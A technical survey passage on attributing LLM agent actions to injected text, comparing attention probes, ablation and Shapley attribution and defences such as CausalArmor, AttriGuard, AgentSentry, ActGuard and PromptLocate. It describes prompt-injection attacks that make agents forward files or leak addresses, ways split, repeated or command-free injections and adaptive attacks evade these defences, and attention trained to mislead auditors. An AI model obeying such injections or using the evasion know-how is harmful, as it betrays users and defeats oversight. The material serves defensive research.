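The probe performs best at the last token before the action. That token comes after everything in the context, so its position doesn't show which email was responsible. Editing the injected text stops attacks at least as well as editing the last token, though the probe performs worse on the injected text. The advantage from editing the injected text is only three runs out of 96 in each model, too small to show that it matters more. Ranking positions by probe performance would put the injection second, or third in Llama, where the last token of the tool output had an AUROC of 0.858. Editing that token was less effective, leaving 44.8% of attacks successful.

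In longer runs, the relevant information is spread across more positions. When Qwen made the unsafe decision at the third step or later, attacks still succeeded 38.6% of the time after a single-token edit at layer 20, and 84.1% of the time after one at layer 24. Across all runs, the success rate at layer 24 was 54.2% after editing one token and 32.3% after editing the whole tool output. Later layers may draw on the tool output again, in which case editing one position would miss some of the information the model uses.

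### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated a similar question in 2019 about networks built much like an attention-pooling probe. An encoder turned each word into a hidden state, a learned attention layer averaged the states, and an output layer made the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) checked whether the words with the most weight were the ones whose deletion changed the prediction most. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

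The average $\tau$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the data, with a recurrent encoder, which mixes information between words. It was about 0.375 higher on average with an encoder that processed each word separately. This difference is expected if mixing makes information readable at positions other than the one it came from. A large language model mixes information far more thoroughly than those recurrent networks, so there is little reason to expect better agreement from a probe on its hidden states.

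Jain and Wallace also showed that very different weights often give the same prediction. For one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. They concluded that attention weights should not be treated as explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had trained a model that produces these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found them separately for each text, after detaching the attention from the network that computes it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, not necessarily the only one. They also pointed out that some of the data sets were poor tests, because a network with equal weights on all words did almost as well.

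Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether trained weights carry information by passing them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On medical records of patients with and without diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The trained weights evidently pick out useful words. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with deletion convincing, and that comparison is the relevant one for finding a trigger.

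*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) took the criticism further by training models whose actual attention weights can mislead an auditor. An investigator who trains the probe has no reason to do that, so the worry applies more to the attention of an agent that someone else trained.

### Recent tests

A language-model agent can give high attention to text that it then fails to follow. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, examined 198 cases in which a model chose the wrong tool from a list. The correct tool's description received more attention than any other tool description in 80% of these cases, compared with 21% expected by chance. An investigator who used attention to find the text behind the wrong choice would usually have been led to the description of the correct tool.

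Changing attention can change a model's action even when the attention peak is a poor guide to the action's cause. When Chen increased attention to the correct description, the model recovered in 90.9% of the failures, compared with only 18.2% when that description was moved to the front of the list. In two models, increasing attention helped most in the last quarter of the layers and made results worse in either of the first two quarters.

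*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gave a model prompts that forbid it to say a certain word, then compared its attention when it failed and when it succeeded. In the hardest prompts, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases.

The closest parallel to a probe on a language model comes from factory inspection. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) studied Clef-flash, a model in which a small decision head reads the hidden states of a large backbone network and answers questions such as whether a part has a defect. The model detected defective parts with an average AUROC of 0.924 on one benchmark. But when Lee used the head's attention as a map to rank defective pixels above normal ones, the AUROC was 0.391, which is worse than guessing. A map that favoured the centre of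 the image scored 0.760.

Lee hid all the image tokens from the head's attention, and the head's detection accuracy did not change. The backbone had already moved the relevant information into summary states at the question and the last token, and the head used those. The defect's location could still be recovered from the backbone, with a score of 0.863 using its attention from the question to the image and 0.897 by comparing its image states with those of 60 normal images. But the backbone's attention scored below the centre map when the question was not about defects.

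This result comes from one model tested on images, and the head's attention ranked defects clearly below chance in only about half of the 15 products. Still, it shows that a detector can be accurate, and its backbone can contain the defect's location, while the detector's own weights are highest elsewhere.

### What the remedies lose

One way to deal with mixing is to look for the rise in a score instead of its peak. If $p_i$ is the probe's score after the agent has read email $i$, the email's contribution is

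$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}.$$

Suppose the six scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.77. The peak is at the fifth email, but the largest rise, 0.67, is at the fourth. Under causal attention, the fifth email cannot affect the score at the fourth, so it is sensible to look for the trigger where the score rises most. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work by Abdelnabi and colleagues that detects injected tasks using a related signal, the change in a model's hidden states from before to after it processes external text.

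This approach can fail if the trace forms only when the model starts its reply, because the scores at the ends of the emails may then stay flat. In the inbox run, an assistant turn begins after each email, so the probe can read the position where exposure signals were strongest. If one tool result contained six emails, researchers would have to cut the context after each email and add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The rise in score also misassigns credit when triggers interact. If an attacker splits an instruction between the second and fourth emails, the fourth may get nearly all the credit. And if the score is already 0.95, a second complete instruction can barely raise it.

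Encoding each email separately prevents mixing between emails, so a high score for the fourth email has to come from the fourth email. Jain and Wallace's better results with encoders that keep words apart offer some indirect support. But separate encoding also removes context, and as Yu and colleagues stress, whether a command is authorised depends on the task. "Forward contract.pdf to this address" is a planted instruction if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate one if the user asked the agent to do whatever that email requests. Adding the user's request in front of each email would restore this distinction. However, each email would still be encoded without the others, so an instruction spread over two of them could look harmless, and the states would not show whether the agent was about to comply in the actual run.

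Attention sinks are a further problem for methods that read the model's own attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tokens that receive a great deal of attention despite carrying little information. In widely used language models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that the softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Ignoring the first token is not enough, because punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

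Gao and colleagues, whose locator uses attention weights, handle attention sinks during training. Their loss counts errors on harmless tokens more heavily when those tokens receive far more attention than average. In an ablation on one model, this lowered the false-positive rate from 0.417 to 0.056, while the share of attacks caught fell only from 0.946 to 0.927. A stronger setting made the results worse.

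Applying the penalty requires knowing which high-attention tokens are harmless. Gao and colleagues get this information from labelled spans, which trajectory-level training is meant to avoid needing. Safe runs could supply some of it, because all of their tokens are negative under the standard assumption, and sinks such as the first token occur in every run. But the penalty doesn't correct for mixing. If the greeting in the fifth email draws attention because its hidden state contains the planted instruction, it isn't a sink, and training the probe to ignore it could discard the signal that made detection possible.

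## How can one measure which part caused an action?

Suppose an agent forwards contract.pdf after reading several emails. The most direct way to test whether the fourth email caused this is to remove it, give the model the rest of the context, and measure how likely the model still is to forward the file. Investigators can do this for a single run, without training a probe or collecting labels. They could also use the results to check whether a trained locator picked the right segment in runs where nobody planted the trigger. But the effect of removing one segment depends on which others remain.

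### Three ways to take a context apart

Let $N$ be the set of outside segments in the context, here the six emails, and let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of the action when the context contains only the system prompt, the user's request and the segments in $S$. The action is always the exact call that forwarded the file, even if the model would do something else with the shortened context.

Leave-one-out attribution, the $\Delta$ that Kim and colleagues use, removes one segment from the full context:

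$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Keep-one-only attribution does the reverse and measures how much a segment achieves by itself:

$$\mathrm{KOO}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory, averages a segment's effect over all the sets of other segments that it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

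The Shapley value of email $i$ is also the average rise in $v$ when that email is added, over all possible orders of adding the emails one at a time.

Suppose the attacker puts the same command in the second and fourth emails. With either copy in place the model forwards the file with probability 0.90, and with neither the probability is 0.01. Now suppose instead that the attacker splits the command, so that the second email names the file and the fourth names the address. The probability is then 0.90 with both fragments and 0.01 with one or none. The scores are easier to read as differences in probability:

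| Score for each of the two emails | Two copies, either enough | Two fragments, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.89 |
| Keep-one-only | 0.89 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.445 | 0.445 |

Leave-one-out misses the copies because the other copy still does the job. Keep-one-only misses the fragments because neither works alone. For the copies, the Shapley value averages a rise of 0.89 when the email arrives first and zero when it arrives second, and for the fragments it is the other way round. (In log-probabilities, 0.89 becomes $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$ and 0.445 becomes 2.25.)

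So the Shapley value identifies both emails in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish the cases. An investigator can distinguish them by computing the two cruder scores and comparing them. The difference matters because deleting one fragment would have stopped the attack, but deleting one copy would not have.

### Doing it with fewer model calls

Leave-one-out needs $n+1$ model calls for $n$ segments, and keep-one-only needs about as many, each on a much shorter context. Exact Shapley values need a call for every subset, or 64 calls for six emails and more than a billion for thirty. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a limited number of random orderings of the segments, which takes about $n$ calls per ordering.

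ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the usual starting point for language models. It removes random subsets of the context, records the probability of the original output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the result from which segments were present:

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of segment $i$. The fit pushes small weights to zero, on the assumption that most of a long context doesn't matter. By default, the method uses 64 random subsets.

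In the two cases above, a plain linear fit to the probabilities, with each email present half the time, gives weights of 0.445, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods give different results when an attacker repeats the command more often. With five copies, a given copy changes the outcome only if the other four are all absent, which happens in 1 of 16 random subsets, so its weight falls to about 0.056. Its Shapley value is 0.178, because it comes before the other four in one fifth of the orderings.

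*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for Shapley attribution by searching groups of texts to find the $K$ most influential ones.

1. It divides the context into somewhat more than $K$ groups of texts.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single text.
3. It keeps the $K$ best groups and discards the rest.
4. It splits each remaining group in half and scores again, until every group is a single text.

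With 200 texts, $K = 5$ and five random orders per round, this takes about 290 model calls, compared with 1,000 for ordinary Shapley estimation with five orders. TracLLM also averages only each text's largest effects across the orders, for example the top 20%. With five copies of a command, the top fifth for each copy should consist mostly of orders in which it came before the others, so its score would return to about 0.89. TracLLM can also run several attribution methods and give each text its highest score.

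Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley scores finds every responsible text if $K$ is large enough and the texts are either copies, any one of which is sufficient, or fragments, all of which are necessary. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as two copies of each fragment.

The researchers tested TracLLM on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. For prompt injection, they took a long document, inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places, and cut the document into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they planted five false texts in a database, each of which could usually produce the wrong answer by itself, and had the model answer from 50 retrieved texts. Precision is the share of the texts returned by TracLLM that were malicious.

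| Method | Precision, injections in long documents | Seconds | Precision, planted false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Keep-one-only | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

(The columns are for the MuSiQue and Natural Questions data sets. ContextCite had 500 random subsets here, to make its cost comparable.)

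These results fit the example with copies. Every attack in these tests came in five versions, each more or less sufficient alone, so leave-one-out did very badly and keep-one-only did very well. On injections, keep-one-only matched TracLLM's precision in about a hundredth of the time. On planted texts, TracLLM was ahead by only 0.02 to 0.03 on each of three data sets. The case for TracLLM therefore depends on attacks that need several texts together, and these two tests contain hardly any. An investigator with a long context and little time could reasonably start with keep-one-only and move on to a slower method if no segment stands out.

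Attention weights can provide an estimate with even less computation, if one can correct for their unreliability as explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which treats the attention from each head as a separate feature and uses ablations to learn how to weight the heads to predict what happens when a source is removed. After this training, one pass through the model supplies the attention weights for a new context, and the paper reports results on a par with methods that use many ablations per output. *AttnTrace* (2025) needs no such training. It averages only the most attended tokens in each text, so that a long text doesn't dilute its one important line. It also repeats the calculation on random parts of the context, because several copies of an injection would otherwise split the attention between them. The paper reports higher accuracy than TracLLM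 with much less computation. Both methods only estimate the effect of removal, so they would need to be checked against actual removals for a new agent or a new kind of attack.

### Following a run step by step

Emails in a retrieved list have no natural order, but the steps of an agent's run do. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use that order to attribute an agent's final action $a$. They reveal the run to the model one step at a time and record the log-probability of the action after each step:

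$$\psi_i = \log P(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The gain $g_i$ is the score of step $i$. If the probability of forwarding the file is 0.002 after the third email, 0.71 after the fourth, 0.66 after the fifth and 0.60 after the sixth, the gains for the fourth, fifth and sixth emails are 5.9, −0.07 and −0.10. This method takes one model call per step, and each call uses the run up to that step, with no steps removed from the middle.

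A gain is also the effect that Shapley attribution would compute for one order, the one in which things happened, without averaging over other orders. If the second and fourth emails each contain a copy of the command, the second gets all the credit, but if each contains only a fragment of it, the fourth does.

The agent's own steps can also score highly. In one of the runs that Qian and colleagues examined, the user told a delivery-monitoring agent about a heavy rainstorm, and the agent moved a package to the garage. The step where the agent recorded the storm in its memory scored highest, even though the information came from the user. An investigator who sees a high score on a step like this has reason to look further back.

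Within a high-scoring step, they then score each sentence $s$ in two ways. With $C$ as the context up to and including that step,

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus s), \qquad \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a \mid C).$$

Drop is leave-one-out, and hold is close to keep-one-only. The final score is their sum, in which the full context cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) + \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

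The score thus compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. With the same probabilities as before, each of two copies scores $\ln(0.90/0.90) = 0$, each of two fragments scores $\ln(0.01/0.01) = 0$, and a harmless sentence scores $\ln(0.01/0.90) \approx -4.5$. The responsible sentences therefore rank first in both hard cases, and the score needs only two extra model calls per sentence. It fails if the attacker includes two copies of each fragment, because each of the four sentences then doesn't trigger the action alone and can be removed without preventing it, just like a harmless sentence.

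The evidence that this works on agents is limited. Qian and colleagues built eight trajectories with Llama-3.1-70B as the agent. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to the final action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The top-scoring sentence was correct 93.75% of the time for drop and hold, and 81.25% of the time for leave-one-out and ContextCite.

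These percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, which suggests that the comparison rests on a difference of two cases out of 16. Even if the 16 cases were independent, 15 correct answers would be compatible with a true hit rate of about 70%. The annotators also judged which sentences looked responsible for the action, but nobody removed those sentences to see whether the action changed. The test covers only sentences within the steps that the first stage selected, so it doesn't measure how often that stage selects the wrong step.

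One of the four cases discussed at length resembles the inbox run. A user asks for the latest email about a project, the email contains a command to send the user's address to an outsider, and the agent complies. The method gave the email the highest score of any step, and the planted command the highest score of any sentence in the email. This shows that the method can find a blatant injection in a short run with one suspicious email. It doesn't show how the method would do with sixty tool outputs, or with a trigger that doesn't read like a command.

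### Attribution as a defence

Several defences run a causal test before the agent acts. Evaluations of these defences provide more evidence on agents, but they mostly measure whether the attack fails, which only indirectly shows whether the test found the right text.

CausalArmor, the defence by Kim and colleagues, runs only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending or deleting something. It removes the user's request and each tool result in turn, and a smaller model, substituting for the agent's own, computes the log-probability of the action each time. These removals are independent, so the smaller model can process them in one batch. CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action, because longer calls produce larger differences. If removing a tool result lowers the score more than removing the user's request does, another model rewrites that result and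 the agent chooses again. The smaller model needs to be fairly capable. The defence caught most attacks when that model had more than eight billion parameters, and nearly all when it had more than twelve billion.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) rewrites the tool outputs instead of deleting them. A language model turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send the report. AttriGuard then asks the agent for its next step again, using the rewritten outputs and holding the agent's earlier actions fixed. If those actions could change, small differences between the two runs would build up and look like effects of the rewriting. AttriGuard blocks any originally proposed tool call that doesn't reappear in an equivalent form.

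*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays the agent's decision after each tool result under up to four conditions. The tool result is either the original or a cleaned version, and the instruction is either the user's request or a fixed question about whether the tool result contains an attempt to control the agent. The answers to that question identify the lines to remove. The main sign of an attack is that the agent no longer proposes the action when the tool result is cleaned and the user's request is unchanged. The method also checks for trends across three successive tool results, in case an attack builds up gradually. Because it compares actions and doesn't need probabilities, it works with models available only through an API.

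Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, look for a smaller unit, chunks of 80 to 180 characters. At each step the agent also predicts one to three tools it might plausibly use next. If it then picks a different tool $f$, ActGuard removes each relevant chunk $s$ from the history $H$ and compares the effect on $f$ with the effect on an expected tool $f'$:

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{|f|}\log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \frac{1}{|f'|}\log\frac{P(f' \mid H)}{P(f' \mid H \setminus s)},$$

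where $|f|$ is the number of tokens in the tool's name. Say removing a chunk lowers the probability of "send" from 0.60 to 0.10 and raises that of "read" from 0.20 to 0.70. If each name is one token, the first term is 1.79, the second is −1.25, and $\Delta$ is 3.04. A chunk that merely made every tool less likely would score near zero. ActGuard merges near-duplicate chunks beforehand, which deals with exact copies of an injection, though an attacker could presumably reword them enough to keep them separate. A language model then judges whether the chunks it has found are malicious, and ActGuard masks only those.

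All four teams report results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Agent model | Attacks that succeed, without and with the defence | User tasks completed under attack, without and with | Time under attack, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 32.5%, 50.9% | 2.0 |
| AttriGuard | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 33.0%, 0.0% | 31.3%, 50.0% | 2.8 |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 33.2%, 0.0% | 36.8%, 76.8% | 1.9 |
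| ActGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 33.9%, 0.4% | 36.6%, 59.9% | 2.0 |

The first three rows use the same family of attacks, messages disguised as important notes from the user. The times are less comparable because AttriGuard's was measured on a different family of attacks, AgentSentry's with the model Qwen3-Max, and ActGuard's on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer runs. Without an attack, AgentSentry takes 2.2 times as long as running with no defence. CausalArmor takes only 1.2 to 1.3 times as long, because it rewrites tool results only after an alarm.

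When there is no attack, the defenses have mixed effects on the share of tasks completed. CausalArmor lowered it from 92.8% to 86.6% with Gemini-3-Pro but raised it slightly with Gemini-2.5-Flash. AttriGuard raised it from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini-2.5-Flash but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama-3.3-70B. AgentSentry's effect ranged from a five-point drop to a three-point gain. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard raised it from 46.7% to 48.3% and cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%.

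Zhang and colleagues tested two rival defences and got much worse results than the rivals had reported. Averaged over three families of attacks, CausalArmor let through 12% to 13% of attacks, depending on the model, and AttriGuard let through 1.5% to 7.3%. The models, the benchmark version and some of the attacks differed from those in the rivals' own tests, but CausalArmor still let through 4% to 13% of the important-message attacks, which its own paper also uses. Teams have little reason to tune a competitor's defence carefully, so I'd treat the near-zero figures in the table, including AgentSentry's, as what each method can achieve when its designers run it.

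All three defenses did worse on longer runs. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacked workflows in which the planted text took effect only later, passed through the agent's memory, or was spread over several sources. The attack succeeded in 11 of them against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard.

Attackers also do better when they know how the defence works. He et al. gave an automated attacker a description of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. A competing defence failed in 82% of cases under the same kind of attack.

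### Checking the scores

A good attribution score is faithful, meaning it matches what happens when someone changes the input. There are two common ways to measure faithfulness, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both for ContextCite.

The first is to remove the $k$ highest-scoring segments and see how far the log-probability of the action falls:

$$D_k = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus \text{top-}k).$$

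A large drop shows that the chosen segments mattered together, but a small drop doesn't show that the method chose the wrong ones. If the second and fourth emails hold copies of a command and a method ranks them first and second, $D_1$ is zero and $D_2$ is 4.5. Anyone who reports only $D_1$ would wrongly conclude that the method had failed. Wang and colleagues use a behavioural version of the same test for TracLLM, comparing how often the attack succeeds before and after they remove the top-ranked texts.

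The second is to draw new random subsets of the context, add up the scores of the segments in each, and correlate these sums with the actual results. This tests all the scores, including those of harmless segments. It also exposes the limits of adding scores up. For the two copies, a linear fit to the probabilities predicts 0.23 with neither copy, 0.68 with one and 1.12 with both, while the true values are 0.01, 0.90 and 0.90. Over the four possible subsets the correlation is 0.82, and no other pair of positive weights on the two emails would raise it. The two fragments give 0.82 as well. (The impossible prediction of 1.12 is one reason to work with log-odds.)

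A faithful method can score lower on accuracy if the benchmark counts only planted text, because it will point to harmless text when that text triggers the action. The success of a defence is a third kind of evidence, but it is weaker for localization, since deleting everything the agent had read would also stop the attack. One of AgentSentry's experiments does help show whether attribution adds anything. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that cleaned every tool result in which the audit question had turned up something suspicious, whether or not the agent's action depended on it. About as many attacks survived, but the simpler version interfered with 21 of 36 harmless workflows, compared with six for the full system. The main benefit of the causal test was apparently that it avoided false alarms, since it did little to stop attacks.

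### Unnatural edits, other actions and blame

All the methods above infer what caused an action from contexts that the agent never saw. If an email is removed, the context may still contain a reply to it, and a model might behave oddly for that reason alone. Any notes the agent wrote after reading the email also remain, and they can keep the action likely, which makes the email seem to have had little effect. Kim and colleagues found a small sign of this in their defence. When they cleaned the tool results but left the agent's reasoning in place, attack success rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

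Rewriting the text is gentler than deleting it but still has side effects. With AttriGuard's lightest rewriting, which only flattened structured data, 12.2% of one type of attack still succeeded. Stronger rewriting stopped all attacks of that type. But when He and colleagues let the agent work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% when the rewritten text was used only for the check. The rewriting had evidently removed some useful information along with the commands. If an edit changes the agent's behaviour, the cause may therefore be the loss of an instruction or the loss of a fact, and the edit alone can't distinguish between them. Cutting a harmless passage of similar length from the same email gives some idea of how much the editing itself contributes.

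Fixing the action causes a different problem, because the model may switch to another unsafe action. Suppose the model has a 0.60 chance of forwarding contract.pdf and a 0.05 chance of sharing it through a public link. Deleting the sentence with the attacker's address changes these to 0.05 and 0.50. The score for forwarding is $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$, so the sentence looks decisive, but deleting it only lowers the chance of a leak from 0.65 to 0.55. He and colleagues define the influence of outside text on one call as a difference in log-probability, and its influence on the agent's overall behaviour as the divergence between two distributions over all calls. The second measure would register the switch to a public link, but it would register a switch to a safe action just as readily.

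Ideally, an investigator would measure the probability of any unsafe action, $P(\text{unsafe} \mid S)$. This can't be read directly from the model, so the investigator has to run the agent repeatedly on each edited context and count the runs with an unsafe action. Estimating a probability near 0.60 to within ten percentage points takes about 90 runs. Leave-one-out on six emails would then need over 600 runs, which is feasible after a serious incident but not for routine monitoring.

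An attack can also change an action's contents while the tool and recipient remain correct. In half of AgentSentry's long workflows, the attacker got the agent to read more than it should have and include the material in a message the user had asked for. Comparing actions at a single step mostly missed this, and without the check on trends the attack succeeded in 43 of 48 cases instead of seven. ActGuard needed a similar addition, a search of earlier tool outputs for the text of suspicious arguments, such as an address or a URL. Without that search, attack success on one part of AgentDyn rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

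For an investigator, the most important objection is that part of a context can influence an action without being to blame for it. Nobody would call the user's request a trigger in a run that Qian and colleagues describe, where an agent answered two questions from a document and the request scored higher than the document, as it should. CausalArmor's alarm relies on this pattern, but many legitimate actions depend more on what the agent read than on what the user said. If a user writes "deal with my inbox", each reply will depend mostly on the email it answers. This may partly explain why, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks and AttriGuard in 21% to 26%. He and colleagues excluded the clearest cases of delegation, along with attacks that involve no tool call, which removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases from their evaluation.

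The opposite error is also possible. Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks to get around AgentSentry. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. Those two contained no command and instead presented a false recipient as fact. The text caused the harm, and a deletion test would probably have pointed to it, but a system that looks for commands to remove would find none in it.

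Judging blame therefore takes a second step, which uses information about what the user authorised. In ActGuard, the choice of model for this step strongly affected precision and task completion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system recognised 98% of the malicious chunks, but only 69% of the chunks it flagged were malicious, and the agent completed 24% of user tasks under attack. With GPT-5-mini, the system recognised 97% of the malicious chunks, 88% of the chunks it flagged were malicious, and the agent completed 48% of the tasks. Attack success was about 2% with either judge.

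## How accurately can current tools find an injected instruction?

On texts of about a hundred words, the best published tool recovers nearly all the words of an injected instruction. Accuracy is lower on contexts of a few thousand tokens, and there are no published results for any of the five tools in this section on runs as long as those reviewers struggle to read. The tools also look for different things. PromptLocate and PISanitizer search for injected instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them. AttnLocate and AgentWatcher start from the agent's actions, and DriftNet labels the steps of a finished log.

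### Searching with a detector

In October 2025, Jia and colleagues released PromptLocate, which finds the injected words in a text already known to contain an injection. An injected prompt often has an instruction and the data it applies to, such as "Is this review positive?" followed by a review. Detectors react to instructions and tend to miss the data, so PromptLocate searches for each separately.

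1. It cuts each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Cutting only between sentences would fail when the attacker's text begins in the middle of one.
2. It uses a detector to find the segments that contain instructions. The detector is a language model whose prompt tells it to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, an instruction in the text has probably distracted the model. PromptLocate looks for the shortest opening stretch of text that the detector flags, marks the last segment of that stretch, removes it and searches again, until the detector passes what remains.
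3. It looks for injected data between the marked segments and after the last one.

Suppose the newsletter in the fourth email has eight segments and the planted instruction becomes recognisable in the fifth. The detector passes the first four segments, flags the first six, and then flags the first five, so three calls identify the fifth segment. With 200 segments, this binary search takes about eight calls. It assumes that once the detector flags the text, it will keep flagging it as more segments are added.

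For the third step, let $a$ and $b$ be two marked segments and $s$ the user's instruction. PromptLocate gives each position $j$ between them a score,

$$\mathrm{CIS}(j) = \log P(S_{j+1:b-1} \mid s, S_{1:a-1}) - \log P(S_{j+1:b-1} \mid s, S_{1:a-1}, S_{a+1:j}),$$

leaving out any segments it has already marked. The score is positive if the segments from $a+1$ to $j$ make the text after them less likely, which suggests that they don't belong. If the newsletter's closing lines have a log-probability of −80 after the genuine opening and −86 with the suspected data in between, the score is 6. PromptLocate marks the shortest stretch that has a positive score and leaves a remainder the detector passes. If no stretch qualifies, it marks everything up to the next marked segment or the end of the text.

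Jia and colleagues measured accuracy with ROUGE-L, an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the predicted and true injections. PromptLocate scored 0.94 to 0.98 across seven attacks, with 4,900 texts per attack. Three attribution methods (leave-one-out, keep-one-only and Shapley) scored 0.21 to 0.78.

That comparison makes attribution look worse than it is. Half of the attribution baselines return only the highest-scoring segment, while an injection usually covers several. Under one of the optimised attacks, these baselines had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 and a recall of about 0.63, so they would nearly always have led an investigator to the right email. The measure also counts injected text that the model ignored. The simplest attack had a success score of 0.28, compared with 0.58 when the model received the attacker's task openly. Many responses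 therefore had some other cause, and an attribution method should identify that cause instead of the injection.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, accuracy varied by environment:

| Environment | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Travel | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
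| Messaging | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Office | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The words that PromptLocate missed in the messaging environment seem to have been mostly harmless by themselves. In one case, it removed a command to send someone a link but left the attacker's introduction and signature, so its recall was 0.70.

### Why the search works with a weak detector

Jia and colleagues adapted an existing detector to fragments by adding 500 clean and 500 contaminated fragments to its training data. It still misses 63% of contaminated segments when it reads them one at a time. Some of the missed segments contain only data, which the third step can find. Others contain part of an instruction, such as "forward the attached", which looks harmless alone. In a group search, the detector reads each piece together with the text before it, so it has a better chance of recognising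 the instruction once that text includes enough of it.

The high scores depended little on the group search, though. When Jia and colleagues applied the adapted detector to each segment separately and kept the other steps, ROUGE-L fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The third step probably made up for many of the detector's misses by marking text next to the segments it had flagged. Without that step, the score was 0.89.

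The group search raised ROUGE-L from 0.55 to 0.92 with the original detector, which was trained only on whole texts. It also helps when an attacker spreads an instruction over several items. In the product-review test described earlier, the adapted detector missed 32% of the malicious reviews and flagged 44% of the genuine ones when applied to each review separately. Group search and the third step together reduced these rates to 2% and 1%.

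Most of the test inputs were very short. In one set, the texts averaged 7.5 segments of 10.8 words each, or about 81 words. A timing test used texts of 76 and 356 words. The inbox run, at 1,200 tokens, would be longer than any of these.

Jia and colleagues also tested a locator based on hidden states, which bears on the earlier suggestion to look for a rise in a probe's score. They adapted a signal from Abdelnabi and colleagues that tracks how far a model has drifted from the user's task. If $d_i$ is the drift at word $i$, the locator cuts the text at the word $m$ that maximises

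$$\mathrm{mean}(d_m, \dots, d_n) - \mathrm{mean}(d_1, \dots, d_{m-1})$$

and treats everything from there on as injected. It reached a ROUGE-L of 0.76. The attack in this test puts the injection at the end of the text, which suits a method that makes a single cut. An instruction in the middle of an email would probably be harder to locate this way.

### Finding a span in the agent's attention

AttnLocate (Gao et al., August 2026) starts from the tool call the agent is about to make and searches for the text that guided it. It adapts the design of software that finds objects in images to search a sequence of tokens instead.

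1. It averages the agent's attention over the heads in each layer and then over the layers, giving the most weight to layers about two thirds of the way up.
2. It keeps only the attention from the tool call to outside text. For each outside token, it computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of this attention, along with a learned combination.
3. A small neural network reads these numbers and predicts, at each token, whether the token is inside a guiding span and how far away the two ends of the span are.
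4. A separate output estimates whether any outside text guided the call. If this estimate is too low, AttnLocate returns nothing.
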